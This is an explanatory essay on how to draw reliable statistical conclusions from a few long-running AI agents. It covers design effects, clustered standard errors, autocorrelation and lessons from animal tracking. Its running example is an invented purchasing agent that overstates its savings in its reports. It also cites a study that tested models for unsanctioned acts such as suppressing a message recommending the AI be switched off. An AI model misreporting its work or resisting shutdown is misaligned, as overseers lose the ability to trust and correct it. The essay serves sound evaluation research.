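# Drawing reliable conclusions from a few AI agents observed over long periods

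## Agents, dispositions and what counts as one observation

An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text) connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, and set to work towards a goal over many steps. Many agents keep nothing from one task to the next. Others carry over notes, files and unfinished work from day to day, and run for weeks or months. People who deploy or study such an agent want to know how it tends to behave, for example whether it reports its results truthfully or stays within its budget. They usually have a very long record of very few agents, often only one. Researchers in ecology, medicine and neuroscience have faced the same problem for decades, since thousands of measurements may come from two lakes, one patient or six mice. Many of their statistical methods also apply to agents.

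### Models, agents, sessions and actions

An agent can be long-running without being switched on all the time. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines these agents as ones whose behaviour depends on earlier information, beyond the current prompt or task. An operator must be able to recover the same agent after an interruption, and the agent must have its own lasting records, which it can change and which affect what it does later. This definition includes an agent that runs once a day and reads the previous day's notes, but excludes a program that runs continuously and erases everything between requests.

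The agent needs its notes because the model it runs on usually stays the same from day to day. A model is a set of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and any number of agents can run on the same weights at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a passage quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". One remedy is Anthropic's memory tool, which lets Claude create, read, update and delete files outside its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at one time. Another program, called the harness, calls the model in a loop and passes its requests to the tools. An agent is therefore one running copy of a model with its own instructions, tools and accumulated memory.

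A session is one bounded stretch of an agent's activity, such as a day, a task or a conversation. (Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word more broadly, for the complete log of an agent's events.) Within a session the agent takes single actions, such as sending an email, opening a file or placing an order.

In an invented example, an office runs a purchasing agent for six months. Each session covers one purchase and ends with the agent's short report of how much money it saved. An auditor compares the reports with the invoices and finds that the agent overstated its savings in 30 of 600 sessions, or 5%. If a session takes about 40 actions, the study covers about 24,000 actions, 600 sessions, one agent and one model. A researcher could plausibly report any of these counts as the sample size.

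They are not interchangeable, because parts of the same larger thing tend to resemble each other. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) note in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* that two eyes from one rat will tend to be more alike than eyes from two different rats. Two sessions of the purchasing agent likewise share a memory, a set of instructions and the people in the office.

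Even the number of agents can be disputed. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen, each with its own tasks and memory. Their concern is liability. For measuring behaviour, the convention in *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) is more practical. It counts a controller and its subagents as one unit if they work together as a single system, so seventeen helpers working from one controller's notes do not provide seventeen more observations of the model's behaviour.

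### Dispositions

A glass can be fragile for a century without breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) uses such cases to introduce dispositions, which are properties concerning what an object would do in certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur. Philosophers usually specify a disposition by a stimulus (the glass receives a blow) and a manifestation (it shatters). Manley and Wasserman propose that an object has the disposition if it would show the manifestation in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. Their analysis allows for degrees, so one glass can be more fragile than another. Critics reply that nobody has a clear way to count or weigh the possible cases.

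For agents, the proportion is the natural measure because the same model may act differently when given the same text twice. A disposition here is a tendency to behave in a certain way under stated conditions, expressed as a probability where possible. "The agent exaggerates" is too loose to measure. A testable version is "the agent overstates its savings with probability 0.2 when it has found no discount and expects no audit."

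An AI model's behaviour can depend heavily on the conditions it is tested in. In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models opportunities for unsanctioned behaviour, such as suppressing a message that recommended switching the AI off. They built 11 test environments and independently varied 12 features of them, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what the humans wanted, and whether the instructions discouraged misconduct. From more than 600,000 samples, they estimated the probability of the behaviour for a given model, environment and combination of features. Stated goals, goal conflicts and instructions about misconduct or independence shifted the odds most. The first versions of the tests typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, and the researchers had to alter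 the environments before they had any to study. Anyone who had only the early runs would have seen a clean record from the same models.

A single overall rate hides this dependence. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object to summary scores for propensities partly because such scores shift with the mix of situations in the test. Suppose the purchasing agent found a real discount in 480 sessions and overstated the saving in 5 of them, about 1%. In the other 120 sessions it found no discount and overstated the saving in 25, about 21%. Together these make up the 30 overstatements in 600 sessions, or 5%. If discounts become rarer next year and half of all purchases bring none, the overall rate will rise to about 11%, even though the agent's dispositions have not changed.

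That calculation works because both kinds of session occur in the log. Other kinds may be missing. If no supplier ever offered the agent a bribe, for example, the log can't show how it would respond to one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule for "soluble" that has the same gap, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Under his rule, an object put into water is soluble if and only if it dissolves, but the rule gives no answer for an object that stays dry. Protection can also hide a disposition. A fragile glass in packing material survives a blow, and an agent may behave well only as long as the finance department reads all its reports.

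### How far to trust a rate

The auditor's 5% is an estimate. If the same agent, with the same dispositions, had worked through another 600 purchases of the same kind, the count might have been 24 or 37. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, says more generally that a test score is a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity and should not be confused with it.

The standard error measures the noise in an estimate, which is roughly its typical distance from the true value. The simplest formula divides the spread (standard deviation) of the individual results by the square root of their number. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs 5% of the time, the spread is about 22 percentage points. With 600 sessions, dividing by the square root of 600 (about 24.5) gives a standard error of about 0.9 points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four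 times as many sessions.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 3.3% to 6.7%. If many auditors studied many agents this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

All this assumes that sessions are independent, like coin tosses. This means that if you already know the agent's true rate, the outcome of one session doesn't help you predict the outcome of another. Sessions may not be independent if the agent has a memory. If it once writes an inflated price comparison into its notes and then reuses it, 29 of the 30 overstatements could be repeats of one mistake. Wrongly assuming independence can make standard errors considerably too small, even in ordinary testing. *evalci* cites work by Miller (2024) in which standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same question are more than three times as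 large as the naive ones. Tripling the purchasing agent's standard error would widen its interval to between about zero and about 10%.

Experiments have a stricter criterion, which is what the researcher could have treated differently. Reynolds (2026), in *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*, defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a specific treatment. If four mice in one cage all get drug A and four in another all get drug B, the sample size is two, because the researcher assigned the treatments to cages. Analysing the eight mice as eight units is pseudoreplication, the error of treating repeated measurements as independent units. Lazic and colleagues give a human example in which Jim gets the drug and Bob gets the placebo. Even measuring both every day for weeks cannot separate the drug's effect from the difference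 between Jim and Bob.

An office that gives one purchasing agent a new honesty instruction and leaves a second one alone has two experimental units, however many sessions follow. The office could instead use one agent and toss a coin each morning to decide whether it gets the instruction that day. Lazic and colleagues accept such designs, in which periods of time within one individual serve as the units. The result would apply only to that agent, and the days must not influence one another, which is hard to ensure if the agent takes notes.

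### Four things the same record could be about

A target of inference is the agent or set of agents, and the conditions, that a conclusion is meant to cover. Ordinary benchmark testing already requires choosing a target. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) model both accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report* on that work, the intervals for the wider population are larger, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed questions but not across the population, even though both analyses use the same answers. Studies of long-running agents have more targets to choose from, and at least four are in common use.

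**This agent's future.** The office wants to know whether to keep its agent. For this decision, the 600 sessions count as 600 observations if they are independent, and the interval from 3.3% to 6.7% is a fair forecast as long as the purchases, the instructions and the agent's habits don't change.

A second office plans to start a fresh copy of the agent, with the same weights, instructions and tools but an empty memory. For that office, the first office's log counts as one observation because it covers only one agent. Every copy might settle near 5%, as the first office's agent did. Or, of 100 copies, 40 might settle near 5%, 40 near 1% and 20 near 20%. The first office's log could look the same in either case, since even in the second it had a 40% chance of getting a copy that settles near 5%. Another thousand sessions from the same agent would hardly help to distinguish these possibilities,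 but observing a few more agents might.

Copies of the same model may diverge as their memories differ. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, planted personal preferences such as impatience or cost-consciousness in the memories of eight models, then set tasks to which the preferences did not apply. The agents chose worse settings for their tools in 38% to 83% of cases, against 5% to 12% with neutral memories. The scenarios were refined to provoke the effect, so the figures don't show how far ordinary copies diverge, but they do establish that memory alone can make agents with identical weights behave differently. The same question arose in the AI Village, a public project in which models from several companies pursue open-ended goals for months, each with its own computer. During a contest to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 recorded repeated interface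 errors in its memory and came to expect that its next misclick would also be a system bug. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, asks whether a fresh Gemini would have developed the same pattern, but cannot say because the Village ran only one persistent instance of each model.

**The same model in other setups.** The log has no sessions of the model working as a tutor or a programmer, so it cannot show whether the model itself is prone to overstatement and would overstate in those jobs too. *EigenBench* (2025), a measure of value alignment, illustrates the risk of assuming so. Five models each took on five personas, and the persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%. The personas were very different (one was utilitarian, one Taoist, one corporate), and milder instructions would presumably have left the model a larger share. The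 model did affect the scores, but observing one agent in one office cannot separate the model's effect from that of its instructions.

A later version of the model has new weights and may behave differently. Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared the limit of its context window, so they added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not show this tendency in the same harness. Any prediction about the purchasing agent's successor based on the 5% is therefore a guess about how the developer trains models, and an interval calculated from the 600 sessions does not account for that uncertainty.

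### Why so few agents are watched for long

The obvious remedy is to run more agents, but money is one obstacle. The AI Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. It later ran eleven at once for four hours a day, which Tekofsky attributes to increased funding. When nearly every agent in a project runs a different model, adding a second copy of each would roughly double the number of agents to pay for.

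Working deployments have another reason to use a single agent. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from its accumulated memory, and two purchasing agents keeping separate notes in the same office would soon place duplicate orders. The evidence therefore often comes from a single installation. *Springdrift* (2026), which presents a system for persistent agents, draws on 23 days of deployment, 19 of them operating days. Its developers call the evidence limited and list comparisons between several instances among the most important next steps.

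Models also go out of service. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic attributes this to the cost and complexity of keeping old models publicly available, and acknowledges that it limits research. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose full name carries the date February 19, 2025, retired on February 19, 2026. In the current edition, Claude Opus 4.5, dated November 1, 2025, is due to retire on January 22, 2027. An agent that worked one session a day would need almost twenty months to complete 600 sessions, which is longer than the time between either model's date and its retirement.

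## How precision depends on the number of agents and of sessions

A researcher who cannot add more agents can usually observe each one for more sessions. How much this improves precision depends on how much agents of the same kind differ from one another.

### Two sources of error

Suppose a company runs several copies of one agent in separate offices, and an auditor wants to know how often such copies misbehave in general. The auditor has records of J agents, with K sessions each. Each agent has its own long-run rate, the share of its sessions that would contain misconduct if it ran forever. The between-agent variance, B, measures how much these rates differ. (A variance is the square of a standard deviation.) The within-agent variance, W, measures how much a single agent's sessions differ, since some contain misconduct and others don't.

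The auditor averages all the sessions. The result may miss the general rate because the J agents happen to be better or worse than most copies. Averaging J independent draws divides their variance by J, so this error has a variance of B/J. The sessions may also have gone unusually well or badly for these particular agents. That error averages out over all J × K sessions, so its variance is W/(JK). The two errors are independent of each other, so their variances add:

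variance of the average = B/J + W/(JK)

Adding sessions per agent increases K, which shrinks only the W term, so the variance never falls below B/J. Adding agents shrinks both terms.

The B/J term matters only for conclusions about other copies. An auditor forecasting only these same J agents doesn't need them to be typical, so only W/(JK) remains. The formula assumes that an agent's sessions are independent once its long-run rate is fixed. This can fail if the agent remembers earlier sessions.

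### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, r, is the share of the total variance that lies between agents:

r = B/(B + W)

If r is 0, all agents have the same long-run rate, so it doesn't matter which agent a session came from. If r is 1, all of an agent's sessions turn out alike, so a second session adds no information. r gets its name because it is also the correlation between two sessions of the same agent.

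Writing T for the total variance, B is rT and W is (1 − r)T. Putting these into the formula gives

variance of the average = T/(JK) × [1 + (K − 1)r]

The first factor, T/(JK), is the variance that the average would have if all the sessions were independent. The second factor, 1 + (K − 1)r, is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish set out for survey sampling in 1965. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Even a small r matters in a long record, because it is multiplied by K − 1. With 500 sessions per agent, an r of 0.02 produces a design effect of about 11.

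### Four agents and 2,000 sessions

In another invented example, the auditor has four agents with 500 sessions each and finds misconduct in 200 of the 2,000 sessions, or 10%. A yes-or-no outcome at that rate has a total variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If the sessions were independent, the standard error would be 30 divided by the square root of 2,000, or 0.67 points, and the 95% interval would be 10% plus or minus 1.3 points.

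If r is 0.2, the design effect is 100.8 and the standard error is about ten times as large, at 6.7 points. The 2,000 sessions give the same standard error as about 20 independent ones. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is appropriate when the spread is well known, but here the auditor has to estimate the spread between agents from only four of them. The multiplier therefore comes from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom one fewer than the number of agents. For three degrees of freedom it is 3.18, which makes the interval plus or minus 21 points. Ten times as many sessions, 5,000 per agent, would shrink the margin by less than a tenth of a point.

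If r is 0.02, the margin is about 7 points, and ten times the sessions would bring it down to 6.8.

The auditor can calculate these margins without knowing r by averaging each agent's sessions and treating the four averages as the data. Suppose the agents misbehaved in 1%, 3%, 6% and 30% of their sessions. The standard deviation of these rates is 13.5 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of four and multiplying by 3.18 gives a margin of 21 points. If the rates had been 5%, 8%, 12% and 15%, the same steps would give a margin of 7 points. Both logs contain 200 incidents in 2,000 sessions, so an analysis that pools the sessions would treat them as identical.

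An interval of 10% plus or minus 21 points extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate. A symmetrical interval fits poorly when one agent is so much worse than the rest. Its width still shows how little we can learn about the average copy from four such agents.

The same 2,000 sessions would be worth far more if they came from more agents:

| Agents | Sessions per agent | Margin if r = 0.2 | Margin if r = 0.02 |
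|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | ±121 points | ±39 points |
| 4 | 500 | ±21 points | ±7.1 points |
| 8 | 250 | ±11 points | ±3.9 points |
| 40 | 50 | ±4.5 points | ±1.9 points |

The absurd figures for two agents come mostly from the t multiplier, which is 12.7 for one degree of freedom.

With only one agent, the spread between agents can't be estimated, because the estimate divides by J − 1, which is zero. The purchasing agent's 600 sessions give a good estimate of W but none of B, so an interval for its copies requires evidence from other agents.

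### Clustered standard errors

Social scientists use clustered standard errors when their data come in groups, such as pupils in schools, to account for similarities within each group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought the method to language model testing, where the clusters are groups of related questions. A reading test may include a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong.

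The calculation starts with the ordinary variance of the average score. For each pair of questions in the same cluster, it multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall average. If the scores in a cluster tend to be high together or low together, most of these products are positive. The method adds up the products, counting each pair in both orders, divides the sum by the square of the number of questions, and adds the result to the ordinary variance. The researcher doesn't have to know r or assume that it is the same in every cluster.

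On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. *evalci* cites this threefold difference, which comes from questions that share a passage, not from repeated answers to one question. On another reading test, RACE-H, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

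Miller also considers asking a model each question several times, which is like collecting more sessions from the same agents. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, repeats remove at most two-thirds of the variance, and the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

To use clustered standard errors for agents, a researcher would treat each agent as a cluster and its sessions as the questions. With few agents, the resulting standard error is too small. For the agents with rates of 1%, 3%, 6% and 30%, Miller's formula gives 5.8 points, while the calculation from the four averages gave 6.7, because the formula in effect divides by J² instead of J(J − 1), where J is the number of agents. Miller then multiplies by 1.96 instead of 3.18, so the margin is 11 points, about half the correct size. With 588 passages as the clusters, neither difference matters much. With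 a single agent, the deviations of its sessions from their own average cancel out, so the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly such methods fail on real results. Qiu used the public scores of 129 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. He or she repeatedly drew 40 tasks from a few repositories, calculated a 95% interval with a cluster bootstrap, and checked whether it contained the submission's score on all 500 tasks. A cluster bootstrap, which *evalci* also offers, redraws whole clusters at random from the sample many times and records how much the average varies. The intervals contained the full score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one.

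There is no sharp threshold above which clustered methods become safe. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026), a procedure designed for 95% coverage of ten comparisons at once reached only 90.6% to 93.5% with 40 clusters. Scaling by a t distribution raised coverage to 93.8–95.2%. Studies of long-running agents rarely have close to 40 or 50 clusters.

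### Remedies for few clusters

Statisticians have developed corrections for small numbers of clusters, and the t multiplier is the simplest. Qiu points out that such corrections help but still depend on the clusters in the sample. None of them can allow for a kind of agent that the researcher hasn't seen. In the earlier hypothetical case, 40 of 100 copies settle near 5%, 40 near 1% and 20 near 20%, so the average rate is 6.4%. A random choice of four copies has about a 41% chance of including none of the 20 worst. If three of the four settle at 1% and one at 5%, even the t interval ends at 5.2%, below the true average.

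An exact test avoids the approximations but cannot give a small p-value when there are very few units. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a study of AI agents in commerce, took the four test profiles with the largest effects in single runs and reran each one three times. The average effect fell from 229 units of welfare to 38, with an interval from −34 to 109. A sign-flip test, which compares the observed average with the averages from every possible choice of plus and minus signs for the four effects, gave a p-value of 0.50. This is the probability of an average at least this far from zero if each effect were equally likely to be positive or negative. Four effects have only 16 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, which is above the usual 5% threshold however large and consistent the effects are.

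Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, prefer a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a prior, a starting assumption about which values are plausible. In their simulations, where the true scores were known, both ordinary and clustered intervals fell short of their stated coverage in small samples. Intervals from a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster reached it at every sample size. The comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian model, because its prior was the same distribution that generated the simulated data. The prior also assumes large differences between clusters, giving r less than a 2% chance of being below 0.2. This may be much too pessimistic for four copies of the same agent, and data from only four copies can't do much to correct it.

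Qiu's remedy is to estimate r from earlier data. The researcher uses an r of about 0.037, estimated from ten other submissions, to calculate the design effect for the new evaluation, then multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of that design effect. The widened intervals contained the full score 94% to 95% of the time in the concentrated samples, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository. For a single long-running agent, the equivalent would be to estimate r from an earlier group of agents of the same kind doing similar work. But Qiu warns against using one model's r for another, and the values for individual submissions mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. In the four-agent example, those values would give design effects of about 4 and 37.

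### How much agents of one kind differ

Most published intraclass correlations for language models describe questions, not agents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave models the same questions up to 64 times each and calculated r, the share of the variance that lay between questions. On GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tool use, r ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and the difficulty level. On FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. A high value means that a model tends to get the same questions right every time, but it doesn't show whether two copies with separate memories would behave alike.

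Their results show that estimating r accurately requires enough trials per question. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate of r was 0.43 with two trials per question and 0.30 with 64. With few trials, their formula counts some of the noise between trials as a difference between questions.

In Qiu's figures, r varies widely with the kind of cluster. It was about 0.74 for school maths problems made from one template by changing the details, and 0.034 for the median submission when the clusters were software repositories. Adjusting for task difficulty lowered the repository figure to 0.012.

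The closest evidence on long-running agents comes from Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLiveGym*. They built eight tasks in which an agent follows replayed news, markets or social media over simulated weeks. They ran each combination of model and harness three to six times, starting afresh each time, so each run counts as a separate agent here. Among the five strongest models on each task, differences between runs of the same combination accounted for more of the variance than the choice of model, the way of waking the agent, or the interaction of the two.

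In one task, the agent had to report three prices every hour for two weeks. When the harness let the agent decide how long to sleep, the model GPT-5.6 luna got 68% of the prices right on average, with a standard deviation of 43 points between runs. When the harness woke it on a schedule, the average was 99.4% and the standard deviation was 0.4 points. Since every report is either right or wrong, these figures give a rough estimate of r, about 0.7 for the first harness and close to zero for the second. At an r of 0.7, the auditor's 2,000 sessions from four agents would give less precision than six independent sessions.

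Jin and colleagues trace part of the spread to habits that affect a whole run, such as sleeping too long or forgetting the instructions. They consider this variation a real feature of long tasks, not just evaluation noise. Estimates from so few runs are very rough, and the scores measure performance, not misbehavior. Still, the price task shows that r can change from very high to almost zero with the same weights and assignment.

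The design of an agent's memory may matter in a similar way. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) ran tool-using agents three times per setting. In the most variable setting, where the agent searched its memory for text similar in meaning to the current request, the success rates were 45%, 90% and 75%. Agents that relied on written summaries stayed between 80% and 100% in the same tests. In *MemCode* (2026), a system that answers questions from long stored conversations varied much less. Six runs on the same 1,540 questions averaged 78.3% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points. But that system had a fixed procedure and the same conversations each time, and could not adopt a bad schedule in the first week and keep to it.

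### Mixed models with two to five agents

A mixed model is a regression that estimates B and W together, usually by assuming that the agents' long-run rates, or a transformed version of them, follow a bell curve. It can handle unequal numbers of sessions and adjust for the difficulty of the work. Many researchers would use one here, but its estimates still come from the same few agents that the simpler methods use.

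With four agents, the estimate of B is based on only four averages. If the bell curve is right, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation between agents runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed one. With two agents, it runs from 0.45 to 32 times. The estimate of B can also be zero, which happens when the averages are closer together than expected from session noise alone. With two agents, 500 sessions each and a true r of 0.02, this would happen in about 23% of studies. The software would then treat the sessions as independent and report a standard error less than a third of the correct size.

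*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how well the relative standing of five models would hold up with other benchmarks and other scaffolds (also called harnesses). The analysis used the models' results on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds, and left out a model with a missing result. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25. With only five models, its 95% interval ran from 0.00 to 0.88, which is almost the whole scale.

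Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied Bayesian mixed models to 22 agent benchmarks, nine of them from a public leaderboard that used only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. They asked whether a ranking of models would survive a change of scaffold, so scaffolds correspond to agents (J) and tasks to sessions (K). They prove that even as the number of tasks grows without limit, the variance due to the match between model and scaffold, divided by the number of scaffolds, remains. In their data, the reliability of the model rankings was between 0.15 and 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even infinitely many similar tasks would raise it by at most about 0.10. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold had a reliability of at least 0.94.

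Because each benchmark had so few scaffolds, Hardy and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to all nine leaderboard benchmarks. Some AI models and scaffolds appeared on more than one benchmark, which let the researchers separate some of the effects. They note that where no shared AI model or scaffold connects two parts of the data, a prior can still produce an estimate, but the estimate has no support from the data.

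A researcher with two to five agents can also report each agent's rate separately, with an interval calculated from that agent's sessions. Readers learn more from rates of 1%, 3%, 6% and 30% than from an average of 10% plus or minus 21 points, and they can see that one agent accounts for 150 of the 200 incidents.

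## Sessions that depend on earlier sessions

The sessions of an agent that keeps notes are often not independent. If the purchasing agent overstates its savings today, it may be more likely than usual to overstate them tomorrow.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between an agent's behaviour in one session and its behaviour in later sessions. It has a separate value for each lag, or gap between sessions. Lag-one autocorrelation compares each session with the next, and lag-ten compares each session with the tenth after it. One long record is enough for at least a rough estimate, because autocorrelation describes how one agent's sessions vary around that agent's own average. Researchers who follow single patients for weeks also have to allow for it.

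### Where the dependence comes from

Memory files are the most obvious source of dependence between sessions, as when the purchasing agent reuses an inflated price comparison from its notes. Unfinished tasks also connect sessions. A negotiation with one supplier may take two weeks, and an agent that announced a saving on the first day may keep defending the figure until the contract is signed. The agent also works for the same people each day, and a manager who rewards impressive savings in one session will probably reward them in the next.

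Even an agent without a memory can have dependent sessions if its surroundings change slowly. The purchasing agent overstated its savings mainly when it found no discount, so if suppliers stop offering discounts for weeks at a time, the overstatements will cluster in those weeks. The auditor can account for this by calculating separate rates for sessions with and without a discount, but only because the log shows which sessions had one. The auditor couldn't do the same for the manager's mood if nobody recorded it.

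Autocorrelation can also be negative. If the finance department complains after every overstatement and the agent is careful for the next few days, overstatements will be spread more evenly than they would be by chance. The ordinary formula then underestimates how precise the average is. Positive autocorrelation seems more likely for agents that reuse their own notes.

### Effective sample size

The simplest model is first-order dependence, in which each session depends directly only on the one before it. If the lag-one autocorrelation is a, the lag-two autocorrelation is a², the lag-three is a³, and so on.

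For n independent sessions, each with variance V, the variance of the average is V/n. When sessions are correlated, each pair of sessions also contributes its covariance, counted once in each order. In a long record, almost every session has a partner one session later, another two sessions later, and so on, which gives

variance of the average ≈ V/n × [1 + 2(a + a² + a³ + …)]

The series a + a² + a³ + … adds up to a/(1 − a), so the square bracket equals (1 + a)/(1 − a). Dividing n by this factor gives

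effective sample size = n(1 − a)/(1 + a)

The table gives the formula's results for 1,000 sessions of an agent that overstates its savings 5% of the time. The third column shows how many sessions in a row a typical burst of overstatements would last.

| Lag-one autocorrelation | Effective sample size | Average burst | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.1 sessions | ±1.4 points |
| 0.5 | 333 | 2.1 sessions | ±2.3 points |
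| 0.8 | 111 | 5.3 sessions | ±4.1 points |
| 0.95 | 26 | 21 sessions | ±8.4 points |

At a = 0.8, the purchasing agent's 600 sessions provide as much information as 67 independent ones, so the standard error triples. The 30 overstatements would form about six bursts, and the number of bursts is a better guide to precision than the number of overstatements.

The formula can be badly wrong when dependence is weak but lasts a long time. Suppose the sessions without a discount come in stretches averaging 30 sessions, and the agent has no memory. Neighbouring sessions then have a correlation of only about 0.13, because even in a bad stretch the agent is accurate about 79% of the time. The first-order formula would give 600 sessions an effective sample size of about 465. But sessions ten or twenty apart are often in the same stretch, so the correlation falls slowly. Summing it over all lags gives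 an effective sample size below 90.

### Estimating dependence from a record

A researcher can estimate the autocorrelation at every lag from the record and put the estimates into the variance formula, but adding up all of them gives an unreliable result, however long the record is. *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Geyer, 1992) explains why, using computer simulations in which each state depends on the previous one and whose output therefore has the same problem as an agent's log. At long lags the true autocorrelation is close to zero, but each estimate still contains noise. The noise doesn't fade as the lag grows, and the sum includes a large number of these estimates.

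Statisticians therefore give long lags less weight. Newey–West standard errors, which are common in economics, exclude autocorrelations beyond a lag L that the researcher chooses, and multiply the autocorrelation at each lag k up to L by 1 − k/(L + 1).

A block bootstrap avoids estimating the autocorrelations. The researcher randomly draws 30 stretches of, say, 20 consecutive sessions from the record, with replacement, and joins them into a new record of 600. The researcher then calculates the new record's overstatement rate and repeats the process a thousand times. The standard deviation of those rates serves as the standard error. The method resembles the cluster bootstrap, with stretches of time in place of groups. A cruder version, called batch means, cuts the record into equal pieces, averages each piece and treats the averages as independent data. Geyer cites advice to use no more than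 10 to 30 pieces, because each piece must be much longer than the dependence lasts.

All these methods fail if the window or the block is too short. With a = 0.8, the variance should be nine times the ordinary one. A Newey–West window of four lags gives only 3.6 times, so the standard error is more than a third too small. A bootstrap with blocks of five sessions gives nearly the same answer, because it breaks the dependence wherever two blocks join. Longer blocks reduce this error, but the record contains fewer of them, so the estimate is noisier.

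Geyer tested six estimators on 200 simulated series, each 10,000 steps long with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.98. By the formula, each series is equivalent to about 100 independent observations. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 87.5% to 91% of the time. An agent's record is usually much shorter, and at the same autocorrelation, 1,000 sessions would be equivalent to ten independent ones. If all 30 overstatements fell in one burst, no estimator could show with any precision how often such bursts happen.

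Some researchers thin a record, keeping perhaps every tenth session so that the sessions they keep look independent. Geyer proves that, for a broad class of simulations, thinning never makes the average more precise. At a = 0.8, the 100 sessions left from 1,000 are equivalent to about 81 independent ones, compared with 111 for the full record. Thinning makes sense when someone has to read each session. An auditor with time for 100 sessions would get the equivalent of 81 independent ones by spacing them ten apart, but only 11 by reading 100 in a row.

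### What ecologists learned from tracking animals

Ecologists ran into this problem when radio and GPS collars let them locate an animal every few minutes. They often want to estimate the size of an animal's home range, the area it uses for its normal activities. An animal that was beside the river five minutes ago is probably still near it, so hundreds of recorded locations may cover only one corner of the range. The usual methods treated these locations as independent and so underestimated the size of the range.

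In *Testing for Independence of Observations in Animal Movements*, Swihart and Slade (1985) developed a test that divides the average squared distance between an animal's successive recorded locations by the average squared distance of its locations from the centre of its activity. The ratio is about 2 if the locations are independent and close to zero if the animal has barely moved between them.

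They followed one female cotton rat near Lawrence, Kansas, for eight hours a day over six days in December 1982, trying to locate her every five minutes. For the 302 pairs of successive locations, the ratio was 0.50. They then compared locations at longer intervals, and the dependence became negligible at 270 minutes. An eight-hour day fits only two locations that far apart, so the six days contain about a dozen independent ones.

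A long gap between observations did not always make them independent. When Swihart and Slade compared fixes more than 19 hours apart, the ratio fell sharply again, and 35% of the fixes taken 24 hours apart were within 10 metres of each other, apparently because the rat had a daily routine. An auditor who reads only the purchasing agent's Monday sessions could make a similar mistake if the agent prepares its weekly summary on Mondays.

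*Rigorous home range estimation with movement data* (Fleming, Fagan and colleagues, 2015) showed that conventional estimates of an animal's home range get worse as tracking collars record its position more often, because positions recorded closer together in time are more strongly correlated. The paper presents an estimator that models this autocorrelation. *Autocorrelation-informed home range estimation* (Silva, Fleming and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule of thumb that the effective sample size for such data is roughly the length of the tracking period divided by the average time the animal takes to cross its range. Thousands of recorded positions may therefore contain only as many independent observations as the animal has made crossings.

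In *An analysis of autocorrelation and bias in home range estimation*, Noonan, Tucker and colleagues (2019) checked how common this was in GPS data from 369 animals of 27 species. Of the data sets, 72% had more than 1,000 location fixes, but only 4% had an effective sample size above 1,000, and 30% had one below 30. The estimator that allowed for autocorrelation gave home ranges about twice as large, on average, as conventional estimators did. According to Silva and colleagues, all but one of the 369 data sets were strongly autocorrelated.

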